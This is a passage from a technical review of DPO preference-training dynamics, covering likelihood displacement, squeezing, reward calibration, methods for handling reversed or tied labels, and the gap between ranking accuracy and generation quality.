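*MaPPO* (2025), a paper on a DPO variant that lowers the probability of rejected responses more gently, reports that Pal, Tajwar and their colleagues showed that DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses too. It also reports that Rafailov and colleagues then argued that this drop was inevitable. Their argument is that log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. But the preferred responses in a dataset aren't a random sample from the reference model, and later experiments found sets of pairs on which the preferred responses became more probable.

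Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived the two equations above in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and named the effect gradient entanglement. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with several losses on the TL;DR summarisation dataset. Under DPO, both log-probabilities tended to fall. Losses with a supervised term on y_w raised its log-probability, as the equations predict, because the extra term increases only the weight on g_w in the update.

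To find out what makes the inner product large, they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. The probability of y_w rose when the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both words were followed by the same ending, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", and fell further when that ending was longer.

The update pushes the probability of the shared words up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". The two contexts are so similar that both pushes act on mostly the same parameters. A less probable token has a larger gradient, so the downward push is stronger if the model gives the shared words a lower probability after "Negative", the wrong label. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives the shared one a probability of 90% after "Positive" and 60% after "Negative". If both contexts used exactly the same parameters, the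 token's log-probability after "Positive" would get an upward push of 0.02 and a downward push of 0.08.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as y_w, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

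Displacement can occur even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers, as Razin and colleagues found using DPO. When they trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens with notable gains were harmless variants, such as a lower-case "yes".

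One explanation starts from the vector that a model stores for each output token. A DPO update favours tokens whose vectors align with the vector of y_w minus the vector of y_l. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of y_w.

Displacement also weakened safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as preferred, and trained the models on these pairs alone. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

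To identify the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal vectors (its hidden embeddings) over the tokens of each response. With H_w and H_l for the two sums, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

This score is an easily computed approximation of the first equation with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the probability of y_w will fall. In tests on three models, each trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five levels of the score, sets with higher scores produced larger falls, and y_w gained probability on the sets with low scores. The number of edits separating the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the falls. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a supervised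 term on y_w also prevented it, but left the refusal rate lower than filtering did.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, had proposed another mechanism a few months earlier, which they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability from nearly all the other outputs to the most likely one. For example, if four outputs have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, one step of size 1 on the logits to push down the last output changes them to 95.8%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 0.2%. The two middle outputs lose more than half of their probability, even though the step targeted only the last one.

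However, DPO also pushes y_w up. If y_w is the 5% output in this example, the full DPO step raises its probability to 12.6%. Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the prompt's internal representation is fixed, a setting like the one Ren and Sutherland analysed, y_w never loses probability. So squeezing alone can't explain displacement, and the pushes on y_w and y_l must also interfere through parameters that change the representation.

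Later work focuses on the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that squeezing grows stronger late in DPO training, when y_l has become very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, traces squeezing to pairs the model already separates easily, on which the gradient weight shrinks but often not enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. If these accounts are right, the shrinking weight that delays flips under DPO also limits squeezing, and a loss that keeps the full weight provides less of that protection.

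### What other pairs do to a ranking

The same reasoning applies between pairs. Let G_i be the gradient of pair i's Δθ, w_i its gradient weight and η the learning rate. A step on many pairs moves the parameters along the sum of all the w_j G_j, so

change in Δθ for pair i ≈ ηβ · Σ_j w_j ⟨G_i, G_j⟩.

The term for j = i is the pair's own contribution, w_i a_i, which is never negative, but the other terms can have either sign. In a single pass through UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs, each pair contributes its own term once, so almost all of the change in its Δθ may come from the other pairs.

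*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this approximation with the gradients held at their starting values. DPO then becomes a logistic regression on the vectors G_i, with every reward margin starting at zero. As in the single-pair calculation, the reference log-ratios affect only how much each Δθ must change to reach zero, not how the parameters move.

A correctly ranked pair can lose its order when the terms from other pairs outweigh its own. Suppose that a = 3 for the pair, that four other pairs each have an inner product of −1 with it, and that every weight is initially 1/2. In units of ηβ, the pair's own term contributes +1.5 per step and the other four contribute −2 in total, so Δθ falls by 0.5. As Δθ falls, the reward margin turns negative and the pair's weight rises. If the other weights stay at 1/2, the decline levels off when the pair's weight reaches 2/3.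 At β = 0.1, Δθ has then dropped by 6.9, which is enough to misrank a pair that started with a lead of 2 but not one that started with a lead of 20. This is one way that pairs ranked correctly before training can end up misranked, and it suggests that most such pairs had narrow leads.

For the same reason, a high weight on a misranked pair doesn't guarantee that its order will flip. With Δref = −20 and β = 0.1, the reference-free logistic loss starts at a weight of 0.88. If a = 3, the pair's own push is +2.6. Six other pairs with weights of 1/2 and inner products of −1 contribute −3, so Δθ falls even though this pair has the highest weight. The hinge loss, with a weight of 1, would only cancel the −3 and leave Δθ unchanged. Other pairs can also help. Under DPO, a pair with βc = 5 has a weight of 0.0067 when it is about to flip, so with a = 3 its own push is 0.02. Ten similar pairs with weights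 of 0.1 and inner products of +1 would push it 50 times as hard.

Razin and colleagues work out the interaction exactly for one-token responses. Their equations imply that another pair's effect on Δθ depends on how similar the two prompts' embeddings are and on whether the pairs share tokens. A shared token increases Δθ if it is preferred in both pairs or rejected in both, and decreases it if it is preferred in one and rejected in the other. For example, if one prompt calls for "Yes" over "No" and another for "No" over "Yes", training on each pair lowers the other's Δθ. The prompt embeddings they checked all had positive inner products, so this can happen even between prompts on different subjects. Pairs with no token in common leave each other's Δθ unchanged in this model, although they can still lower the probability of each other's preferred token.

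In longer responses, shared features such as length or style probably have the same effect as shared tokens. If the preferred answer is the longer one in most pairs, updates from those pairs will tend to reduce the reward margin on the few pairs where it is the shorter one.

### Reward calibration

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, ask how a loss should balance its two pushes so that y_w doesn't fall and y_l doesn't rise. (This is a different group from the one that ran the flip experiment.) They write every loss as a push of strength d_w along g_w and a push of strength d_l against g_l. With ρ for the cosine similarity of the two gradients, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ / (‖g_w‖ ‖g_l‖), the condition when ρ is positive is

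ρ · ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖.

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability when the ratio is below the band, and both gain when it is above. For the pair with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below this band, so DPO lowers the probability of both responses. As ρ approaches 1, the band narrows to a single point.

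Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes so that d_w/d_l equals ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. This changes the loss's gradients but not its value. To save time, they estimate the gradient lengths from the model's last trainable layer, and they smooth the ratio over successive steps. The balance should therefore suit a typical pair but may fall outside the band for an unusual one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues had suggested the same target ratio in 2024. The newer paper adds the argument for placing the ratio in the middle of the band and tests it across many losses.

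In the example, calibration multiplies the push on y_w by 1.22 and the push on y_l by 0.82. The log-probability of y_w then rises by 0.8 instead of falling by 1, and that of y_l falls by 1.2 instead of 4, but Δθ rises by only 2.0 instead of 3. More generally, the algebra shows that calibration never makes Δθ grow faster on a single DPO pair with the same weight and learning rate, and that it slows the growth whenever the two gradients differ in length. Calibration may therefore delay the correction of a wrongly ordered pair while it keeps the probability of y_w from falling.

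On Pythia 2.8B, DPO without calibration often lowered the likelihood of both responses. With calibration, the margin more often grew without y_w becoming less likely. Calibration also raised DPO's average score on four benchmarks from 26.9% to between 28.4% and 29.0%, depending on the smoothing, and a judge model favoured the calibrated version's answers. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average over six benchmarks rose from 44.8% to 45.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from sampling error.

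DPO's largest gain, from 24.3% to 36.4% on Mistral 7B, seems more likely to reflect a broken run or an evaluation fault than a typical benefit of calibration. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, which is about what guessing would achieve. Its scores on three of the benchmarks match those of another failed run to two decimal places, but its score on the GSM8K maths problems was normal. SimPO, whose uncalibrated Mistral run had no such problem, gained 0.01 points. The main results don't include ranking accuracies or flip counts, so they don't measure the effect on misranked pairs.

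### Length and hard pairs

In the flip experiment, the pairs with the largest reference errors were much longer than the easy ones. The relative length of the two responses also matters. Razin and colleagues noticed that y_l is often the longer response in pairs with high CHES scores, while y_w is often longer in pairs with low scores. Almost all inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses are positive (over 99% for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer y_l adds more positive terms to the score.

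This suggests that misranking and displacement tend to affect different pairs. When y_w is long, its raw log-probability is low, so the model tends to misrank the pair, but the low CHES score predicts that y_w will gain probability in training. When y_l is long, the model tends to rank the pair correctly from the start, but y_w is more likely to lose probability. Razin and colleagues also distinguish the two problems, noting that a preferred response often remains more probable than the rejected one even after it loses probability. But the split by length is an inference from separate findings, and a direct count on misranked pairs could overturn it.

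### Flips that lower both responses

Some pairs will still flip because training lowers the probability of both responses. The earlier pair, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, can serve as an example. If its reference error is 20 and the gradients keep these proportions, Δθ reaches zero once the log-probability of y_w has fallen by 6.7 and that of y_l by 26.7. Any further increase in Δθ counts as a correction in the ranking accuracy, although the model is now nearly 800 times less likely to write the preferred response than before training.

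The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability these two lose must go to other responses. Chen and colleagues warn that these may be undesirable responses outside the dataset. The two responses themselves lose a negligible amount, because a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token starts with a probability of about 10^−87. The loss matters because the probabilities of similar responses move with theirs. Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of responses resembling y_w or y_l, and none gained probability during DPO. In the safety experiment, refusals as a whole became rarer.

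A developer can check for this by logging the log-probability of y_w alongside ranking accuracy and separating the corrected pairs where that log-probability rose from those where it fell. Where it fell, the ranking was corrected only because the log-probability of y_l fell more.

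## When a misranked pair should be left alone

A loss that quickly corrects misranked pairs does so even when the label is wrong. If the label is reversed, a model that "misranks" the pair has the order right, and training on that pair makes the model worse. If the two responses are about equally good, the label is close to arbitrary and there is little to correct.

### How many misranked pairs are mislabelled

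Suppose that the reference model agrees with people's true preferences on 70% of pairs, and that 10% of labels are reversed at random. Out of 1,000 pairs, the counts are:

| Order according to the labels | Label correct | Label reversed | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference appears wrong | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| Reference appears right | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |

A pair that the model ranks against its label is more than four times as likely to be mislabelled as other pairs, but most of these labels are still correct. Reversing the model's ranking of all 340 such pairs would fix 270 real mistakes and spoil 70 correct rankings, raising true accuracy from 70% to 90%. Measured against the labels, accuracy would appear to rise from 66% to 100%. Correcting all 340 is therefore better than correcting none, and a selective method has to identify the 70 mislabelled pairs without leaving many of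 the 270 mistakes uncorrected.

In general, if the model's true accuracy is a and the share of reversed labels is ε, the mislabelled share of the disputed pairs is

aε / ( aε + (1 − a)(1 − ε) ).

The share of disputed labels that are wrong exceeds one half only when a is greater than 1 − ε, so reversing all of them helps only if the model is more accurate than the labels. If a is 50%, the share is ε, and the model's disagreement gives no information about whether a label is wrong.

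On HH-RLHF, raw ranking accuracy is even lower, at about 46%. If 10% of labels were reversed at random, about 8% of the apparently misranked pairs would be mislabelled, compared with about 12% of the apparently correct ones. So the reference model's ranking would not help find bad labels.

### What one label can reveal

A label can also differ from the majority preference because the rater's own preference does. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first response and that 10% of labels are reversed. Then 34% of labels will favour the second response, with real dissent accounting for 27 percentage points and reversals for 7. Even someone who knew the exact split of opinion would be right only 21% of the time when calling such a label reversed.

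*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives a formal limit on detecting reversed labels. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test for one label errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true difference in reward. This equals the share of people who hold the minority preference, so it is 30% for a 70–30 split. Identifying every reversal among n labels requires reward differences of about log n. For UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, the required difference is about 11, which corresponds to 99.998% agreement on every pair. With one label per pair, a method can reduce the average influence of reversed labels but can't reliably identify them all.

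### Discounting, reversing or easing off

Three recent methods use the margin of the model being trained to judge whether a pair is labelled correctly. For the DPO versions this is the reward margin, which starts at zero on every pair, so being misranked by the reference model doesn't make a pair suspect. A pair becomes suspect when training on other pairs lowers its margin or fails to raise it as much as theirs. The earlier pair with Δref = −20 and Δθ = −12 has a positive reward margin, so it looks well labelled even though the model still misranks it.

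**RW-DPO**, the method of Luo and colleagues (October 2026), gives each label a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. It models the chance of seeing the recorded label as

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p),

where p is the model's probability that the label is correct. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 1/2 ignores the pair, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty makes it costly to lower w, so labels that the model agrees with, or contradicts only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1.

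To determine whether a misranking is mild, RW-DPO divides each pair's reward margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation. In the language-model experiments, it lowers the pair's weight, w, once the margin is more than 0.85 standard deviations below zero. Its update formula implies that w settles at 0.90 for a pair one standard deviation below zero and 0.64 for a pair two below. The weight never falls below 0.54, so no labels are reversed in these experiments. But when the raw margin is near zero, a pair's update is about 2w − 1 times DPO's, so a weight of 0.64 makes the update nearly three quarters smaller than DPO's.

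**PLC-DPO**, which Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, proposed in August 2026, can reverse a label outright. It subtracts the running average from each reward margin, divides by the running standard deviation to get z, and scores three possible states:

- clean: a constant plus z/τ₁
- flipped: a constant minus z/τ₁
- tied: a constant minus |z|/τ₂

The temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ set how strongly the evidence counts. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that sum to one, for the clean, flipped and tied parts of the loss. The clean part trains on the label, the flipped part trains on its opposite, and the tied part pulls the reward margin towards zero. A zero margin means Δθ = Δref, so the tied part restores the reference model's order, even if that order is wrong. Training begins as plain DPO, then PLC-DPO applies the correction more strongly where one state clearly dominates.

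Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin, it starts to discount a label at a higher margin than RW-DPO does. Suppose the average margin is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.8, and a pair has a margin of +0.2. RW-DPO leaves the pair's weight at 1 because the model ranks the pair as labelled. PLC-DPO computes z = −1 and, with equal constants and both temperatures at 1, puts 79% of the weight on "flipped".

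**γ-PO**, introduced in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, June 2025), gives each pair its own target margin, raising it where the model's margin is large and lowering it where the margin is small or negative. With a fixed target of 1, pairs with margins of −1 and +2 get gradient weights of 0.88 and 0.27. If γ-PO moved their targets to 0.8 and 1.2, the weights would be 0.86 and 0.31. Like FocalPO, it shifts some weight away from pairs the model misranks. But its regulariser treats the targets as shares of a total, so they must be positive, and a pair with a negative margin always keeps a weight above 1/2.

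Sun and colleagues describe this as smoothing the labels of ambiguous pairs, meaning that training treats each label as possibly wrong, but their formula does the opposite for many such pairs. For example, lowering the target from 1 to 0.9 on a pair with a margin of +0.5 corresponds to a smoothing of about −9%, so training treats the label as more than certain.

### Results with reversed labels

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 0% to 30% of the labels reversed at random. They included two older corrections, cDPO and rDPO, which are given the reversal rate. cDPO smooths every label equally, while rDPO adjusts the loss to cancel the expected effect of the reversals. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

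| Method | None reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO's performance declines steadily as reversals increase, while that of the two selective methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, stays steady up to 30% reversals. The results are averages over three seeds, and the differences between the two selective methods are too small to rank them.

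Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO on the same base model with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels reversed. On the Vicuna benchmark, it won 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels. The benchmark has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, each method was compared with DPO trained on the same labels. PLC-DPO roughly matched DPO when the labels were clean (50.0% and 50.9%) and won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons when 30% were reversed. ROPO, which filters out suspect pairs, came close to PLC-DPO on both datasets with reversed labels (69.3% and 68.7%), but won only 25.9% of comparisons on one of the datasets with clean labels.

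To test γ-PO, Sun and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with 10% or 20% of the preference labels reversed. The table shows the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard.

| Labels reversed | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 29.0% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9% | 26.3% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 1.6 |

γ-PO stays ahead, but it loses 4.3 points as the noise rises to 20%, and SimPO loses 3.8. This is evidence of a general advantage in that setting, not of resistance to bad labels. Cho and colleagues' noise test fits that reading: γ-PO's win rate fell from 51.9% with 5% of labels reversed to 31.3% with 30%. Its average over their 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark was 49.7%, about level with DPO.

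### Whether the corrections land on the bad labels

Removing the flip step from PLC-DPO lowered its average win rate over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%. Only removing the warm-up and confidence gate lowered it more, to 48.9%, while removing the tied state lowered it to 57.6%. This ablation used UltraFeedback without any added reversals, so it can't show that the flip step helps by repairing wrong labels.

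Evidence is mixed on whether the corrections fall mainly on reversed pairs. In Cho and colleagues' test with 20% of labels reversed, the average "flipped" weight was 0.47 on reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others. A randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher weight than an intact one 73% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that reversed pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's correction at the three noise levels, exactly what chance would give. However, Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model, which had already trained on every reversed label twice, whereas for RW-DPO they used weights recorded during the second pass.

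RW-DPO targeted reversed pairs better than chance, but imprecisely. It lowered the weight of about 30% of the reversed pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. As the noise rose, 24%, 40% and then 50% of these down-weighted pairs were really reversed. The formula above gives 16%, 30% and 42% for a model with 63% accuracy, which is roughly what RW-DPO scored on clean held-out pairs. Flagging only the stronger disagreements is therefore somewhat more precise than flagging all of them. In simulations where the reversals affected only clear-cut comparisons, RW-DPO found 95% of them and 91% of its flags were correct, but real preference data offer much weaker evidence of which pairs are reversed.

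With 30% of labels reversed, DPO ranked 65.3% of clean held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. Accuracy should have improved if these two methods mainly repaired labels. Both also had higher win rates than DPO when no labels had been deliberately reversed. Existing mistakes in UltraFeedback could explain part of that gain. Removing opposing updates may also move the model further in the same number of steps. After one pass, RW-DPO won 48.8% of comparisons against DPO trained for two passes, PLC-DPO won 48.5% and DPO won 37.8%. A DPO baseline trained for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would help to separate these explanations.

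### Close calls

A pair of responses with nearly equal quality needs different treatment from a mislabelled pair, because its label is arbitrary and reversing it produces another arbitrary label. Such close pairs are common; Pang and colleagues found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. Models are also most likely to misorder these pairs through ordinary estimation error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested this by spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order. Accuracy rose most on the pairs that had been closest together, and the benefit shrank as the data grew. A model's disagreement with the label on a close pair is therefore weak evidence that either the model or the label is wrong.

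PLC-DPO has a "tied" state for close calls but gives it little weight. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated responses, and PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. When they scored such data with a model trained on the normal pairs, the tied weight averaged 0.094 on the tied pairs and 0.084 on the rest, while the "flipped" weight differed more, averaging 0.194 on the tied pairs and 0.127 on the rest. PLC-DPO apparently handles ties mostly by treating them as possible reversals. On human comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, the tied weight rose as it should, but only slightly, from 0.081 where annotators were unanimous to 0.100 where most of them called a tie.

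When two responses' ratings differ by less than 0.5, as they do for 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, Pang and colleagues' MixDPO trains only on the preferred response instead of comparing the two. If both responses are good, a reversed label does little harm, because the model still learns from a good answer. But the rule depends only on the rating gap, so the model would also learn from a bad answer if both were bad. Adding an absolute quality threshold could prevent this.

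A weak preference is not necessarily arbitrary, either. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined HelpSteer3, whose annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases in which all the others agreed on which response was better. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. Leaving out cases where the others disagreed inflates both figures, but a weak preference shared by several annotators clearly predicts another annotator's choice better than chance.

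The method they proposed in September 2026 separates the strength of a preference from the uncertainty of the prompt:

loss = −log σ( (reward margin − target margin) / q ).

The target margin grows with the strength of preference that annotators stated, and q is a scale between 1/2 and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt. When the reward margin is 0 and the target is 1, the gradient weight is 0.73 at q = 1 and 0.31 at q = 2. An uncertain prompt, which has a larger q, therefore gets smaller updates, but its target and preference label stay the same. To fit q, Khorasani and colleagues trained five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far each model's margins were above or below the targets on the remaining fifth.

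With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a length-normalised version of the loss, the method won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts. The same loss with q fixed at 1 won 62.0% and 56.6%, so the learned scale seems to account for a good part of the gain. The researchers used a single seed and did not test the method with deliberately reversed labels. They also state that q may reflect the pilots' errors or task difficulty rather than annotation noise.

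The earlier *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) handled uncertainty in almost the opposite way. Its main loss multiplies the implicit reward of an uncertain response by a factor above 1. If both responses are equally uncertain, this amounts to raising β for that pair, which makes the first update larger, but later updates fade sooner and the pair settles closer to the reference model. Dividing by a large q makes the first update smaller and lets Δθ settle further away. Both are called corrections for uncertainty, but multiplying suits the belief that an uncertain label should change the model less in the end, while dividing suits the belief that noise has hidden a larger true difference.

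### When disagreement entrenches the model's errors

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both assume that a model's disagreement with a label is evidence against the label. This is reasonable because a pair's early margin comes mostly from updates on other pairs, so a negative early margin means that those pairs, taken together, contradict the label. If labelling errors are random and most labels are right, the other pairs are a sensible guide to whether the label is correct.

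A model's ranking is a poor guide to whether a label is wrong when the pair is an exception to a pattern in the data. If most preferred answers are long, a better short one looks mislabelled. One DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model ranked only 15% of RM-Bench pairs correctly when the better response had the worse style. If 10% of the labels on such pairs were reversed at random, fewer than 2% of the labels that contradicted the model's ranking would be wrong, compared with 39% of those that matched it. Reducing the weight of the contradicting labels would preserve the model's preference for style, and reversing them would strengthen it.

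Systematic labelling errors cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues describe a case where a minority of labels are wrong in a consistent direction. These labels pull DPO towards the wrong preference, and RW-DPO, which starts from DPO's solution, stays near it. In their simulations with biased reversals, RW-DPO still pointed closer to the true preference than DPO did when 10% to 30% of labels were wrong, but at 40% no method recovered the true preference.

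PLC-DPO's safeguards mainly address early mistakes. Only 1.9% of its total correction came in the first fifth of training, and extending the plain-DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training barely changed its detection of reversed labels. Waiting longer doesn't help if the model keeps the same bias throughout. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors. They also checked the "flipped" weights against a separate reward model and found fair agreement, but that model was the judge in most of their win-rate tests, so the check can't expose a bias it shares with those tests. The scale q carries a related risk, because the network can learn to give less weight to a kind of prompt if all five pilots fail on it.

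Evidence from outside the model avoids this circularity. Houliston and colleagues took their uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of reward models, but an ensemble trained on the same labels can share their biases. A second human label is more informative. In the opening example, suppose a developer collects a second label for each of the 340 disputed pairs, and each new label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If the two labels match, the chance that the first is wrong falls from 21% to 3%, and training can safely correct the model. If they differ, the chance rises to 70%, and the pair is better left out until a third label resolves the disagreement.

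## Whether better ranking produces better responses

Users see only the responses a model generates, and these can get worse while its ranking accuracy rises. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ranking accuracy and response quality improved together only while the trained model was still close to the reference model. Later studies also found models that ranked pairs more accurately without generating better responses.

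### Why the two can part

Ranking accuracy depends on which of two fixed responses is more probable, while the quality of generated text depends on every response the model might write, weighted by its probability. The table shows two possible outcomes of training for an invented prompt.

| Response | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_w (good) | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| y_l (bad) | 2% | 1% | 2% |
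| All other good responses | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| All other bad responses | 37% | 67% | 7% |

Outcome A corrects the pair but lowers the chance of a good response from 61% to 32%, while outcome B leaves the pair misranked and raises that chance to 91%. Likelihood displacement, in which probability moves away from preferred responses, can produce a result like outcome A. In practice, the two responses in a pair hold a far smaller share of the probability than in this example, so their order is an even weaker guide to how the rest is distributed.

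The responses in the pairs may also be unlike anything the model would write. UltraFeedback's responses come from seventeen models, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker ones. The model being trained can learn to rank a weak model's mistakes below GPT-4's answers even if it has never made those mistakes itself. Its own typical mistakes may not appear in the data.

Ranking still has some connection to generation, because the same parameters produce both. Learning that one answer is better than another can teach the model something about good answers in general, but how much carries over to the responses it generates has to be measured.

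### Win rate during DPO training

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and win rate during a DPO run on HH-RLHF, using Pythia 2.8B and the same settings as in the flip experiment. At successive checkpoints, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge compared its answers with the reference model's. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

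Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but beyond a certain distance win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. This happened before validation loss reached its lowest point and while test loss was still improving, so it was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have missed the one with the best win rate.

The early agreement between ranking accuracy and win rate is weak evidence for ranking accuracy in particular. The loss was falling and the average reward margin was growing at the same time, so almost any measure of training progress would have correlated with win rate. Later, all of these measures kept improving while the responses got worse, which counts against them as measures of response quality.

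The experiment used only 500 prompts, so a single win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Ranking accuracy also rose only modestly. The distance moved and training time increased together, so it is unclear from this run which of them mattered.

### Scaling the reference term

The second experiment of Chen and colleagues varies how strongly the loss depends on the reference model:

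loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − γΔref) ).

Here γ is the second coefficient in Cho's version, divided by β. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference. They trained Pythia 2.8B for five passes at each of nine values of γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and compared the best model from each run.

With the scaling, the loss on a misranked pair must fall below −log σ(βγc) before the model ranks the pair correctly. For β = 0.1 and a reference error c of 20, this threshold is 0.693 at γ = 0, 0.127 at γ = 1 and 0.018 at γ = 2. A lower γ should therefore make high ranking accuracy easier to reach.

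The results resembled those of the first experiment. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together among models whose weights stayed close to their starting values, but moved in opposite directions among models whose weights changed more. The two measures moved in the same direction across the runs with γ at 1.25 or more, a range that includes four of the nine models and excludes ordinary DPO.

Chen and colleagues correctly describe a larger γ as a stronger influence of the reference model, but this does not mean that minimising the loss keeps the model closer to the reference. The next table shows where Δθ would settle with 70% agreement and β = 0.1.

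| γ | Pair with Δref = −20 | Pair with Δref = +20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| 1 | −11.5 | +28.5 |
| 2 | −31.5 | +48.5 |

At γ = 1, each log-ratio moves by 8.5. At γ = 0 and at γ = 2, one pair's log-ratio moves by 28.5 and the other's by 11.5. A γ of 2 exaggerates the reference model's existing order, including its mistakes. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so the log-ratios in a real run don't settle at fixed values like these. But a high γ also gives correctly ranked pairs the larger starting weights, as in Cho's version. The experiment therefore changes both which pairs receive the largest updates and how far the model moves, and either could affect the responses.

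Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the reward margin too hard damages a model's ability to write, which it acquires mostly in pretraining. This would explain why distance from the reference model matters and why they recommend refreshing the data with the model's own responses once the two measures start to diverge.

### Higher accuracy without better responses

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) by adding training data on which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Their loss requires the stronger pair's reward margin to exceed the weaker pair's current margin. If the stronger pair has a margin of 1.5 and the weaker one 0.8, the gradient weight on the stronger pair is σ(0.8 − 1.5) = 0.33, compared with 0.18 under DPO. The weaker pair gets no update from that comparison.

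They simulated the judgments from UltraFeedback's ratings and built the comparisons in two ways. With equal sampling, every pair is the stronger one in the same number of comparisons. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time, so pairs with a large rating gap are the stronger one more often and receive more of the training.

The accuracy below is reward accuracy on test pairs. UltraRM, a reward model from the makers of UltraFeedback, judged the direct comparisons with DPO.

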